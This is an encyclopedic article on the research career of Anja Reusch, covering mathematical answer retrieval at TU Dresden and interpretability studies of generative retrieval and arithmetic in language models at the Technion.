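# Anja Reusch: research career from information retrieval at TU Dresden to interpretability at the Technion

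## Education at TU Dresden and doctoral research on finding answers to mathematical questions

Anja Reusch is a computer scientist who works on information retrieval, the science of search, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained language models. Reusch earned a first degree and a doctorate at TU Dresden, a university in eastern Germany, and became a postdoctoral researcher at the Technion in Israel in August 2024. Reusch's doctoral research was on finding existing answers to questions that mix English and formulas. Reusch and colleagues built systems for this task, entered them in an international evaluation with good results, and then examined what the systems had learned about mathematics. They found, among other things, that a retrieval model relied on rather shallow cues.

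Reusch completed a Diplom, an older German degree that combines bachelor's and master's study, in September 2019. For the thesis, Reusch explored two ways to correct grammatical errors in English when labelled examples are scarce or missing: variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress a sentence into a compact code and rebuild it, and backtranslation, which creates training pairs by running a model in the reverse direction. Reusch had spent a semester at Tohoku University in Sendai, Japan, in 2015/16 and another at the natural language processing lab of the National University of Singapore in 2018. Reusch then did a doctorate in the Dresden Database Research Group, finishing in May 2024.

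Wolfgang Lehner co-authored nearly all of the Dresden papers, and Maik Thiele most of those up to 2022. Julius Gonsior and Claudio Hartmann joined as co-authors for the last one, in 2024. The TU Dresden publication list also includes side work on generating recipes and searching program code, and a 2022 paper led by Gonsior on active learning, in which a model picks the next examples for people to label. *MAMUT* (Drechsel, Reusch and Herbold, 2025), a later side project, presented a framework that modifies existing formulas to generate specialised training data for language models.

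### The models and their parts

The Dresden systems are transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Attention, the first main part of a layer, lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, so that the vector for an *x* can come to reflect the equation around it. The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP) or feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received. In the notation of *Effective Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding* (2022), slightly simplified, a layer computes

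H′ = LayerNorm(H + Attention(H)), and then LayerNorm(H′ + MLP(H′)),

where LayerNorm rescales the numbers. Interpretability researchers call the running sum that every part reads from and adds to the residual stream.

An encoder turns an input into vectors, one for each token and one for the input as a whole. A decoder produces output one token at a time. Models are usually pre-trained on a simple task, such as guessing hidden words, using a large body of unlabeled text, and then fine-tuned on a smaller set of examples for one task. Most of Reusch's Dresden work used encoders, especially BERT and ALBERT, a smaller version of BERT that saves memory by reusing the same weights in every layer. Google's researchers had trained both on ordinary prose, where formulas are rare.

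### The ARQMath task

ARQMath (Answer Retrieval for Questions on Math) ran from 2020 to 2022 at CLEF, a European conference where teams test search systems on shared data. ARQMath's data consisted of about 1 million questions and 1.4 million answers posted from 2010 to 2018 on Mathematics StackExchange, a website where users answer each other's mathematical questions. In the main task, a system received a newer question and returned a ranked list of up to 1,000 of the old answers.

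Mansouri, Novotný and colleagues (2022) describe in *Overview of ARQMath-3 (2022)* how the organisers chose 100 questions from 2021 for the third round. Each had a known duplicate in the collection, so a good answer was likely to exist. The organisers judged that 12 of the questions depended mainly on their text, 28 on their formulas and 60 on both. Paid students of mathematics and computer science then graded answers from 0 (nothing relevant) to 3 (sufficient on its own). The final test set had 78 questions, with an average of 447 graded answers each.

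Three measures summarise a ranking. The main one, nDCG′, is the total credit for relevant answers divided by the total for an ideal ordering. An answer's credit rises with its grade and falls with its distance down the list. The second, mAP′, counts grades 2 and 3 as relevant and is higher when a system places all such answers early. The third, p′@10, is the share of relevant answers among the first ten. The prime mark means that the scorers first remove ungraded answers from the list. When assessors regraded one another's questions, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. Grading was evidently difficult, which is a reason to give little weight to differences of 0.01 between systems.

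### Building the ALBERT system

The Dresden group's first paper on the problem, *An ALBERT-based Similarity Measure for Mathematical Answer Retrieval*, appeared at the SIGIR conference in 2021. The model did well on questions that depended on their wording, but older, non-neural methods remained better where the formulas mattered. Much of the later engineering was meant to close that gap. Reusch, Thiele and Lehner (2022) described the most developed version of this work in *Transformer-Encoder and Decoder Models for Questions on Math*.

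Users of the site write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which `\sum` stands for a summation sign and `\frac` for a fraction. ALBERT's standard tokenizer broke these commands into fragments like "s" and "um", so the group first added 501 LaTeX tokens to its vocabulary to keep each common command in one piece.

Next came further pre-training on the StackExchange posts, with two exercises. In one, the model guesses hidden tokens. In the other, it receives two pieces of text and decides whether they stand in the right order, so the choice of pieces affects what it can learn. The group cut the posts in three ways:

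- into ordinary sentences;
- into sentences that they cut again wherever a formula of more than three LaTeX tokens occurred, which separates prose from mathematics;
- into parts of formulas alone, cut at relation symbols such as = or ∈.

The best model worked through the three resulting data sets in turn, for 13, 9 and 20 passes.

The group fine-tuned the model to tell right answers from wrong ones. They counted any answer posted under a question as right. For a wrong answer, they picked one at random from a different question that shared at least one tag, a topic label such as "limits". With up to ten right and ten wrong answers per question, this gave 2.8 million question-answer pairs, and they used 90% of them for training.

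To score a pair, the model reads the question and the answer as one sequence, with a special marker in front and another between the two. A small classifier takes the final vector at the front marker and computes the probability that the answer fits:

s(Q, A) = P(label = 1 | Q, A).

Sorting all answers by this number gives the ranking. Because attention runs across both texts, the model can compare a symbol in the question directly with one in the answer. However, every question-answer pair needs its own pass through the network, which takes a lot of computation. Search engines of this type therefore normally use a less demanding method to shortlist answers first. In 2022 the group skipped this step and scored every answer in the collection, which took around three hours for the longest questions.

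For their 2021 entry, described in *TU_DBS in the ARQMath Lab 2021, CLEF*, Reusch, Thiele and Lehner had used less computation. They used only the first two ways of splitting text and scored only answers that shared a tag with the question, but one question still took between ten minutes and an hour. They also tried ColBERT, which encodes questions and answers separately so that the answer vectors can be computed in advance. It handled 100 questions in about six minutes, but its best version reached an nDCG′ of only 0.225 on the 2020 questions, compared with 0.380 for ALBERT.

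### Results at ARQMath-2 and ARQMath-3

| Test questions | Dresden system | nDCG′ | mAP′ | p′@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARQMath-2 (2021) | Best 2021 entry | 0.377 | 0.158 | 0.227 |
| ARQMath-2 (2021) | 2022 system, run on the same questions | 0.454 | 0.228 | 0.321 |
| ARQMath-3 (2022) | 2022 system | 0.436 | 0.158 | 0.263 |
| ARQMath-3 (2022) | 2022 system with extra fine-tuning on graded answers | 0.379 | 0.149 | 0.278 |

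The second round of ARQMath had eleven groups and 36 submissions for answer retrieval, according to Mansouri, Zanibbi and colleagues in *Overview of ARQMath-2 (2021)*. The Dresden entry came second among the teams on mAP′ and first on p′@10. It was further behind on nDCG′, where the leading team scored 0.434, and the Dresden group suspected that the tag filter had excluded relevant answers. An organisers' baseline beat every team on p′@10 with 0.282, but it used links to duplicate questions that no participant could see.

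Seven teams took part in answer retrieval in the third round. One Dresden run had the highest p′@10 of all automatic runs (those without human help at any stage). Its score of 0.278 means that, on average, fewer than three of the first ten graded answers were relevant. On nDCG′, the best Dresden run reached 0.436, compared with 0.504 for the best automatic run from any team and 0.508 for the best run with human involvement. The Dresden system seems to have been strongest at the very top of the list. When Mansouri and colleagues looked only at each system's first answer, a Dresden run again scored highest among the automatic runs, with an average grade of 1.192 out of 3.

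Reusch, Thiele and Lehner credited the gains over 2021 to refined pre-training and more fine-tuning data, but how much each change contributed is less clear. The effect of the fine-tuning data is well supported, since moving from one right and one wrong answer per question to as many as ten raised ALBERT's nDCG′ on the 2020 questions from 0.412 to 0.438 with the pre-training held constant. The evidence on splitting the text is weaker. The model trained on all three kinds of split text scored 0.436 on the 2022 questions, against 0.423 for one trained only on sentences, but it had also trained for 29 more passes, which could account for some of the difference. All the models used the 501 added tokens, so the tokens' separate effect was not measured.

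The choice between BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, another BERT relative, made little difference. With the same data, they scored between 0.407 and 0.416 on nDCG′. The relevance of the pre-training text mattered more. A model pre-trained only on Khan Academy exercises scored 0.372, compared with 0.412 for one pre-trained on StackExchange posts. The group suggested that because the exercises contain no chatter, the model never learned to ignore it.

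Two other entries scored poorly. In the 2021 task of finding formulas similar to a given formula, the group's ALBERT model scored an nDCG′ of 0.154, against 0.555 for the best team. In a 2022 trial of writing answers instead of retrieving them, its version of GPT-2, a decoder from OpenAI, averaged 0.325 out of 3, while the organisers' GPT-3 baseline averaged 1.346. The GPT-2 answers were usually on topic, but some just copied part of the question. The field has since moved towards generation. Zanibbi, Mansouri and Agarwal (2025) link the strong interest in mathematical question answering to large language models in *Mathematical Information Retrieval*.

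### Looking for formula structure inside the models

In the 2022 results, the extra fine-tuning pairs helped most on questions that depended on formulas, where nDCG′ rose from 0.403 to 0.444. Reusch and colleagues suggested this might be because, with more wrong answers per question, more of them would happen to use the same symbols as the question, so the model would have to learn what the symbols meant in context instead of just matching them. Whether the model had learned this could not be determined from retrieval scores alone.

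In *Extracting Operator Trees from Model Embeddings* (December 2022), Reusch and Lehner tested models directly for one kind of mathematical knowledge, the operator tree of a formula. This tree records which operation applies to which parts of the formula. In the tree for m = r/v², the equals sign is at the top, with m on one branch and the fraction on the other. The fraction branches into r and a power, and the power into v and 2. The models were trained on formulas only as LaTeX strings, so any trace of the tree in their vectors had to come from that training.

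The method was probing, which means training a small model to read a property from another model's internal vectors. Reusch and Lehner used a probe that John Hewitt and Christopher Manning had designed in 2019 for the grammar of English sentences. It learns a single matrix B, which defines a distance between the vectors Uᵢ and Uⱼ of two tokens:

d(Uᵢ, Uⱼ) = √((Uᵢ − Uⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (Uᵢ − Uⱼ)).

Training adjusts B to bring these distances as close as possible to the number of steps between the same two tokens in the real tree. If the probe succeeds on formulas it has never seen, the vectors carry information about the tree. Reusch and Lehner trained the probe on 50,000 StackExchange formulas and tested it on another 10,000. They did this for every layer of 13 public models, with five random starts each.

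They reported the rank correlation between predicted and true distances and the share of the tree's edges that the probe recovers. The table gives the best layer's result for the three base models and for the versions that the Dresden group had pre-trained further on ARQMath data.

| Model | Distance correlation | Edges recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.713 | 53.2% |
| BERT, further pre-trained | 0.815 | 70.0% |
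| RoBERTa | 0.703 | 52.6% |
| RoBERTa, further pre-trained | 0.746 | 57.6% |
| ALBERT | 0.631 | 47.7% |
| ALBERT, further pre-trained | 0.680 | 51.3% |

BERT recovers about half the edges without any special training in mathematics, so the informative figure is the gain from further pre-training, which is large for BERT and modest for the other two. Models from other groups mostly improved on their base models too, though MathBERT-custom fell below ordinary BERT on both scores. The tree was easiest to read in the middle layers of BERT and RoBERTa models, as Hewitt and Manning had found for English grammar, and in layers 2 and 3 of ALBERT. The models pre-trained on ARQMath did no worse on a second test set, built from competition problems, so they are unlikely to have simply memorised the test formulas.

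The further pre-trained version of ALBERT was among the best retrieval models at ARQMath-3 and did better there than its RoBERTa counterpart, yet probes recovered much less of the operator tree from its vectors. Reusch and Lehner concluded that this casts doubt on whether the models rely on tree structure when they retrieve answers. They also said explicitly that a probe cannot settle the question, because it shows only that information is present in the vectors, and a model may well never use that information. The paper also suggests that it might be unnecessary to supply operator trees to retrieval models because ordinary pre-training already encodes them, but this encoding helps only if the model uses it.

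Testing whether a model uses information it encodes usually requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher replaces one component's output with another value, often one recorded on a different input, and measures how the model's answer changes. Repeating such tests over many components can isolate a circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out a given task. Reusch did this kind of work later, at the Technion.

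### A reliance on shared variable names

Reusch, Gonsior and colleagues (2024) presented the last Dresden study, *Investigating the Usage of Formulae in Mathematical Answer Retrieval*, at the European Conference on Information Retrieval in Glasgow in March 2024. It examined how a recent encoder model for mathematical answer retrieval uses formulas, testing three possible influences on the model's relevance ratings: the presence of formulas in general, their structure, and the overlap of variable names between question and answer. The model relied mainly on shallow features such as this overlap, so an answer could appear relevant because it used the same letters as the question.

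The group's method of building its 2022 training pairs suggests how a model might learn this habit. Right answers came from the same page as the question, and wrong answers came from other pages. People who answer a question usually keep its notation, while answers on other pages would often use different letters. A model could therefore tell many right answers from wrong ones by matching letters, without understanding the mathematics. Drawing more wrong answers would weaken this cue but not remove it.

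Reusch, Gonsior and colleagues also identified a shortcut in the training data, a regularity that let the model reach the right label while neglecting the structure of the formulas. Removing the shortcut improved overall accuracy, so the analysis also had a practical use. This result is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the data and measured the effect on the task itself. However, they studied only one language model on one task, so it remains unclear how far other mathematical search systems depend on the same cues.

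## Move to the Technion and the study of how generative retrieval models find documents

In August 2024 Reusch joined Yonatan Belinkov's group at the Technion's Taub Faculty of Computer Science in Haifa. The probing study in Dresden had left open whether a search model uses the information in its vectors, and Belinkov's group works on such questions. Belinkov, an associate professor, lists the interpretability, robustness, safety and controllability of models among his research interests. According to the Technion's *Meet Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2026), his work includes ways to erase selected knowledge from a trained model for privacy or security.

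Reusch received an Azrieli International Postdoctoral Fellowship in September 2024 and also had funding from the Ali Kaufman postdoctoral fellowship. The Azrieli Foundation's page *Anja Reusch* describes a project on generative information retrieval (GenIR), a neural approach to search. The project aims to find out how these systems work internally and to make search faster and more efficient. In June 2026, the website of the 2026 Workshop on Actionable Interpretability, which Reusch co-organised, still listed Reusch as a postdoc at the Technion, so Reusch probably still holds that position in late 2026.

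### Search by predicting an identifier

Many neural search systems use either dense retrieval or a cross-encoder. In dense retrieval, a model turns each document into a vector in advance, then compares it with a vector for the query. This is fast, but a single vector can hold only limited information about a document. Cross-encoders, such as the ALBERT system from Dresden, read the query and a document together and are slower. In generative information retrieval (GenIR), one model receives the query and directly outputs the identifier of a relevant document, without a separate index. In her lecture slides *Interpretability of Generative Information Retrieval*, Reusch describes the collection of documents as "part of the model".

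Yi Tay and colleagues popularised the approach in 2022 with a system called DSI. They fine-tuned T5, an encoder-decoder language model, on two tasks. In the indexing task, the model receives text from a document and must output that document's identifier. In the retrieval task, it receives a query and must output the identifier of a document that answers it. The opening of an article on the Harry Potter novels and the query "who wrote harry potter" should therefore both produce the same identifier, such as 1421.

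An identifier can be a sequence of tokens, such as 1-4-2-1, or a single new token that the developers add to the model's vocabulary for each document. Reusch and Belinkov studied the single-token kind, which they call atomic. With atomic identifiers, the decoder needs only one step. It starts from a generic start token, and its layers build up a vector r that depends on the query q. The model then multiplies r by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. If w_d is the row for document d, the document's score, or logit, is, apart from some rescaling,

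ℓ_d(q) = w_d · r(q).

The model ranks documents by this score. The formula looks like dense retrieval, except that the model learns w_d during training instead of computing it from the document's text. The 2024 paper *Generative Retrieval As Multi-vector Dense Retrieval* cites earlier work showing that retrieval with atomic identifiers is equivalent to dense retrieval with one vector per document. However, this equivalence does not explain how the decoder arrives at a suitable r, which Reusch and Belinkov set out to discover.

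### The models in the study

Reusch and Belinkov published the first study from Reusch's postdoctoral project at the SIGIR conference in 2025 as *Reverse-Engineering the Retrieval Process in GenIR Models*. They had released it as a preprint in March 2025 under the title *How Generative IR Retrieves Documents Mechanistically*. Reusch's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, has an entry for each title, so the study is easy to count twice.

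Earlier researchers had not released their trained GenIR models, so Reusch and Belinkov trained five of their own, all starting from T5-large, whose decoder has 24 layers. They trained three on documents from Natural Questions, a question-answering data set, with one using 10,000 documents (NQ10k), one using 100,000 (NQ100k) and one using the entire data set (NQ320k). They trained the other two on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and one of these used automatically generated queries instead of an indexing task. The collections ranged from 10,000 to 220,000 documents.

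The NQ10k model ranked a relevant document first for 40.4% of test queries, a measure called Hits@1. The NQ320k model did so for 20.0% and the standard TriviaQA model for 60.4%. These results were in line with earlier work, so the models seem to be fair examples of the method.

### What the encoder contributes

An encoder-decoder model could find a document in at least two ways. The encoder might identify the document that matches the query and pass this information to the decoder, or it might only represent the query's meaning and leave the matching to the decoder. To distinguish between these, Reusch and Belinkov trained four more models on NQ10k, leaving out a different set of ten documents each time. They combined each new encoder with the decoder of the full model, trained on all the documents, and entered queries for the ten documents left out of that encoder's training.

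These hybrids ranked the right document first in 31 of 40 cases, while the intact model did so every time. If the encoder did the recognising, the hybrids should have failed. Reusch and Belinkov then tried the original T5-large encoder, which had no retrieval training. The right document still came first for most of the queries that the full model had answered correctly. Its average rank fell to 21.66, but a few documents had dropped below 1,000th place, which would account for much of the fall.

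Reusch and Belinkov concluded that the encoder is not the only place where the model stores its documents, and that the decoder does most of the retrieval. The nine failures may have occurred because the decoder was paired with an encoder it had not trained with, so they do not prove that the encoder holds some document information. Forty documents are a small sample, but the result with the untrained encoder supports the same conclusion.

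### Three stages in the decoder

Each decoder layer contains self-attention, cross-attention and an MLP. Self-attention has little to do here, because the decoder processes only one token and there are no other positions to take information from. Cross-attention is the only route by which information about the query can enter. For each token of the query, the encoder supplies a vector eᵢ. A cross-attention head compares these vectors with the current residual stream r, turns the similarities into weights, and outputs a weighted sum:

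aᵢ = softmaxᵢ((W_Q r) · (W_K eᵢ)), o = Σᵢ aᵢ W_V eᵢ,

where the W matrices are learned and the formula leaves out a scaling factor.

Reusch and Belinkov divide the decoder's work into three stages:

- In the priming stage (layers 0–6), MLPs prepare the residual stream in a way that hardly depends on the query.
- In the bridging stage (layers 7–17), cross-attention brings in information about the query.
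- In the interaction stage (layers 18–23), MLPs use this information to raise the scores of relevant documents.

They set the boundaries between stages by measuring how much each component adds to the residual stream, relative to the total change in that layer. MLPs add the most in the early layers, cross-attention in the middle, and MLPs again at the end. In the last stage, except for the final layer, the outputs point against the existing residual stream. They are almost exactly opposed to the first MLPs' outputs, with a cosine similarity below −0.9 on NQ10k, so the late layers may be removing what those MLPs added.

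A large output is not necessarily important, so Reusch and Belinkov turned to activation patching. They took the queries for which a model had ranked a relevant document first, and replaced the output of one type of component throughout a stage. They had initially patched single layers, but this had no visible effect, possibly because other layers can make up for the loss. In one version, they replaced the output with zeros, which removes the component. In the other, they used the component's average output over all correctly answered queries, which removes only what is specific to the query. The table shows the percentage of queries for which the relevant document lost first place, with zeros and then with the average.

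| Model | Component | Stage I (zero / mean) | Stage II (zero / mean) | Stage III (zero / mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ10k | MLP | 92.86 / 0.76 | 7.83 / 5.56 | 96.72 / 48.23 |
| NQ10k | Cross-attention | 4.29 / 4.55 | 21.72 / 20.45 | 39.65 / 42.93 |
| NQ320k | MLP | 34.40 / 3.39 | 30.30 / 17.47 | 99.28 / 71.48 |
| NQ320k | Cross-attention | 15.86 / 16.04 | 50.62 / 53.30 | 41.89 / 50.80 |
| TriviaQA | MLP | 29.89 / 14.70 | 16.94 / 17.58 | 97.51 / 61.67 |
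| TriviaQA | Cross-attention | 15.29 / 18.14 | 64.20 / 54.44 | 60.02 / 71.43 |

As the top left entry shows, the right document lost first place for 92.86% of queries when Reusch and Belinkov removed the Stage I MLPs of the NQ10k model, but for only 0.76% when they substituted the average output. The model therefore depends on what these MLPs contribute, but the contribution can be the same for every query. This is partly because the decoder starts from the same token each time and cross-attention does little in Stage I of this model, so the first MLPs receive nearly the same input for every query.

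The contrast is weaker in the other models. On NQ320k, removing the Stage I MLPs affected 34.40% of queries and averaging them affected 3.39%, so the pattern is the same but the MLPs matter less. On TriviaQA the figures were 29.89% and 14.70%. Averaging did about half as much damage as removal, which suggests that some of what the early MLPs do on TriviaQA depends on the query. Early cross-attention also mattered more in both of these models than on NQ10k, so information about the query probably enters sooner. The exact stage boundaries fit NQ10k best, and Reusch and Belinkov noted that on larger data sets the MLPs of the first two stages seem similarly important and priming may last longer than seven layers.

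Cross-attention gave quite a different result in the same test. In Stage II, replacing its output with the average was about as harmful as replacing it with zeros for both Natural Questions models, so almost all of its useful contribution is specific to the query. One would expect this, since cross-attention carries the query into the decoder.

All three models need the Stage III MLPs, and averaging their outputs was also very harmful. Another experiment suggests that these MLPs hold much of what the model learned about its documents. Reusch and Belinkov undid the effect of retrieval training on one part of the decoder at a time by replacing its outputs with those of the original T5-large on the same query. When they did this to the Stage III MLPs, the right document lost first place for 74% to 93% of queries, compared with 5% to 15% for the MLPs of Stages I and II. Most of the early processing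 seems to come from T5's general pre-training, with retrieval training mainly changing the end of the decoder.

### From query words to document identifiers

Patching shows which components matter but not what passes between them, so Reusch and Belinkov used the logit lens to study this. The technique applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from the middle of the model as though it were the final one. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, showing which words or documents the vector would favour at that point.

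Reusch and Belinkov applied the logit lens to the residual stream and found that the models separate document identifiers from ordinary words in the early layers. The relevant document then moves up the ranking gradually and reaches first place in the last layer. The MLP outputs follow a similar pattern, but the cross-attention outputs show no clear trend. When the researchers computed the final scores on NQ10k from the MLP outputs alone, 67% of the relevant documents stayed in first place and the rest in the top ten. With the cross-attention outputs alone, every relevant document fell below 100th place.

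The output of cross-attention looks more like a list of words related to the query. For "who wrote the harry potter books", the top five tokens for one head in layer 16 included "books", "authors" and the French "ouvrage". For a question about a football championship, the top tokens for another head in that layer included "soccer" and "NFL". Document identifiers made up at most 0.16% of the top 100 tokens for Stage II cross-attention, which is unlikely to be chance because each model has thousands of them in its vocabulary. Reusch and Belinkov compare this to query expansion, an established search technique that adds related terms to a query.

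They also traced which earlier components activate the later ones. An MLP neuron becomes active when the dot product of its input weights p with the residual stream is positive. Since the residual stream is the sum of all earlier outputs c₁, c₂, …, the dot product splits into separate contributions:

p · r = p · c₁ + p · c₂ + …

On NQ10k, the largest contributions to active neurons in Stage III came from cross-attention in Stages II and III. In a similar calculation for cross-attention, the strongest matches were mostly with the Stage I MLPs. These early MLPs write something that later causes cross-attention to fetch information about the query, which is the reason for the term "priming".

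The evidence for this chain is less direct than the patching results. A contribution score describes an ordinary run of the model and does not show what would happen without the contribution. The logit lens shows which words a vector resembles, but the MLPs may use other properties of that vector. Reusch and Belinkov acknowledge that the use of words might just be left over from T5's original training on text.

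### A decoder with 23 active components

To test whether a decoder still works with only the parts considered essential in this account, Reusch and Belinkov removed self-attention from all layers and cross-attention from Stage I, and replaced the MLP outputs in Stages I and II with their averages. Of the decoder's 72 components, 23 still respond to the query (cross-attention in 17 layers and MLPs in six), 18 MLPs contribute constant vectors, and 31 components are removed.

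| Model | Hits@1, full | Hits@1, reduced | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ10k | 40.4 | 38.0 | 94% |
| NQ100k | 22.6 | 17.6 | 78% |
| NQ320k | 20.0 | 16.4 | 82% |
| TriviaQA | 60.4 | 49.7 | 82% |
| TriviaQA, generated queries | 49.8 | 38.9 | 78% |

This is probably the best evidence in the study, because it tests the parts together and on the full test sets, including queries that the models had answered wrongly. It also shows that the account is incomplete, since the reduced decoder lost around a fifth of its Hits@1 on four of the five models. Self-attention may explain some of this loss on TriviaQA, where removing it from a single stage displaced the right document for 13% to 20% of queries.

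Most of the other experiments used only queries that the model had answered correctly. This is common practice and makes sense for studying how retrieval succeeds, but on NQ320k it excludes about four queries in five. The study does not examine failed searches, which might go wrong in any of the three stages. All five models also share the same pre-training, and Reusch and Belinkov suspect that models with different pre-training may learn different mechanisms. The collections were also small, and Reusch and Belinkov cite a comparison in which GenIR models did worse than traditional methods on more than eight million documents.

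Reusch and Belinkov suggest that developers could shorten training by adjusting only the necessary components, and save computation during search by leaving out self-attention and storing the fixed outputs. They did not retrain a model this way or report search times. The count of 23 components covers only the decoder, and the encoder still has to process every query in full, which would limit the saving.

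### Longer identifiers and later research

Adding, deleting or changing a document in a GenIR system normally requires retraining the model, which is a practical weakness. In the lecture slides, Reusch states the goal of editing the collection without retraining. Belinkov had co-authored a 2022 paper on locating and editing facts in GPT models, so the group has experience with a related problem. The finding that retrieval training mainly changes the last MLPs suggests where to try such edits first, but it does not show that they would work.

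The slides also describe a follow-up on identifiers made of several tokens. Here the model generates the identifier y one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) gives the usual score for a complete identifier:

S(y | q) = log π(y₁ | q) + log π(y₂ | q, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | q, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁),

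where π is the probability that the model assigns to a token. Self-attention now has earlier positions to draw on, so its small role in the atomic models might not carry over.

Reusch tested this by patching self-attention at the last token of the identifier. One patch replaced the information it passes on about the earlier identifier tokens, and the other replaced the information about the query. A larger fall in Hits@1 means the model relies more on the replaced information. Self-attention carried both kinds, and the reliance on each varied with the data set and the type of identifier. Cross-attention and the MLPs kept much the same roles as before. The comparison also included a Qwen model, so at least some of the follow-up goes beyond T5. The follow-up therefore supports the main finding about the components' roles, but it restricts the claim that self-attention is dispensable to models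 that use single-token identifiers.

Longer identifiers also introduce an error that cannot occur in atomic models, which score all documents at once. Mekonnen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lost in Decoding?* that beam search, the usual search procedure, keeps only the most promising partial identifiers at each step. It can therefore discard a relevant document because its first tokens received a low probability.

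*Does Generative Retrieval Overcome the Limitations of Dense Retrieval?*, from 2025, compares GenIR with dense retrieval as a whole. It argues that the two differ fundamentally in what they learn and can represent, partly because GenIR stores the collection in the model's own weights. This is compatible with Reusch and Belinkov's results, but it concerns the capacity of such models, not the steps inside the decoder. In *Why These Documents?*, Lee, Heo and colleagues present a model that first generates a path of categories, from broad to specific, and then the identifier, so that users get a reason for each result. Such a path is easier to read than an analysis of neurons, but it does not by itself show which internal computations selected the document.

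## Joint papers on arithmetic, circuit discovery and protein models

At the Technion, Reusch has also co-authored four papers with other first authors. One explains how models do arithmetic, and another explains how they spot repeats in proteins. The other two are about methods for finding circuits. Yaniv Nikankin, a doctoral student at the Technion, co-authored all four and is the first author of two.

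### How language models do sums

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch, Aaron Mueller and Belinkov asked whether language models calculate by a general method, such as column addition, or recall answers from their training data. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none of which had extra training in arithmetic. The prompts were bare arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =", with each number a single token, and the group used only problems that the model answered correctly.

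They found the circuit by activation patching, replacing a component's output on one prompt, such as 226 − 68, with its output on an unrelated one, such as 21 + 17. In Llama3-8B, the main model in the paper, most MLPs mattered but very few attention heads did. Three heads serve all four operations: one copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator and one copies the second number. Addition, subtraction and division each need six heads in total, and multiplication needs 20.

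The usual check on a circuit is its faithfulness, the share of the full model's performance that remains when researchers disable everything outside the circuit. If P is some measure of performance, the faithfulness of a circuit C is

F(C) = (P(C) − P(∅)) / (P(M) − P(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component disabled. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Nikankin and colleagues disabled components by giving them their average output over all the arithmetic prompts, and the circuit scored 0.96 on average. Probes could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 onwards, which suggests that the MLPs in the later layers produce it.

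An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. Neuron n has an activation aₙ, which depends on the input, and a fixed vector vₙ that it writes to the residual stream. If w_r is the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer r, the MLP raises that answer's logit by roughly

Σₙ aₙ (w_r · vₙ).

High faithfulness required only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%. Many of them follow simple rules, which the paper calls heuristics. Some respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder or has a certain digit in a certain place. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one such rule. This figure depends partly on the procedure, which tried a long list of rules and required only a 60% overlap between a neuron's strongest prompts and the prompts that fit the rule.

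When the model computes 226 − 68, neurons in the first MLP add information about each number. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Later, a neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the logits of the 31 numbers in that range. Suppose a second neuron raises the logits of numbers with a 5 in the tens place, and a third raises the logits of numbers that end in 8. Each neuron also boosts many wrong answers, but only 158 gets a boost from all three. The real model combines many more neurons, each with a small effect.

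To test this account, the group switched off all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the sums to which the heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other sums. Some accuracy remained because several other heuristics support each answer, and because some neurons fail to respond to sums that fit their rule. The group then predicted which neurons would matter for each sum, using only its numbers and correct result. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons with unrelated heuristics. In copies of Pythia saved at different points in training, removing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero, so the heuristics do not seem to have replaced an earlier method.

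Nikankin and colleagues reject pure memorisation because the neurons respond to broad patterns that cover many problems rather than individual ones. They reject a general algorithm because they found an unordered collection of rules, which also fails on some problems. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications, even though all the numbers were small. On the problems that the model got wrong, the neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less. A shortage of heuristics did not cause these errors, since more neurons applied to these problems on average. These findings apply to models that store a number like 226 as one token, and a model that processes digits separately might well calculate differently.

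### Later evidence on arithmetic

The main rival account came a few months later. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B do use an algorithm. They found that these models represent a number a as a point on a generalised helix, built from a itself and from pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

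Each pair works like a clock hand that goes round once every T steps. On a dial with ten marks, moving 8 marks forward from 6 leads to 4, the last digit of 16 + 28. The models would add two numbers by combining their angles in this way and then reading off the answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's internal vector for a number with their fitted helix, which raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real vector. This is good evidence that the model uses the helix for addition. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two angles, and the helix of the answer had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models. They accept that a model might use the clock method alongside other methods.

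The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. A neuron that responds once every five numbers fits the helix account, but it would also pass the test for a heuristic about remainders after division by 5. Nikankin and colleagues had already argued that such periodic features, which earlier researchers had found, are only part of the mechanism. The experiments also differed. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers up to 99 and added instructions to the prompt, and GPT-J got 80.5% of the additions right. In the earlier paper, which used numbers up to 300 and no instructions, it got 23% right. The disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about whether many periodic neurons working together count as an algorithm, and the evidence so far does not settle it.

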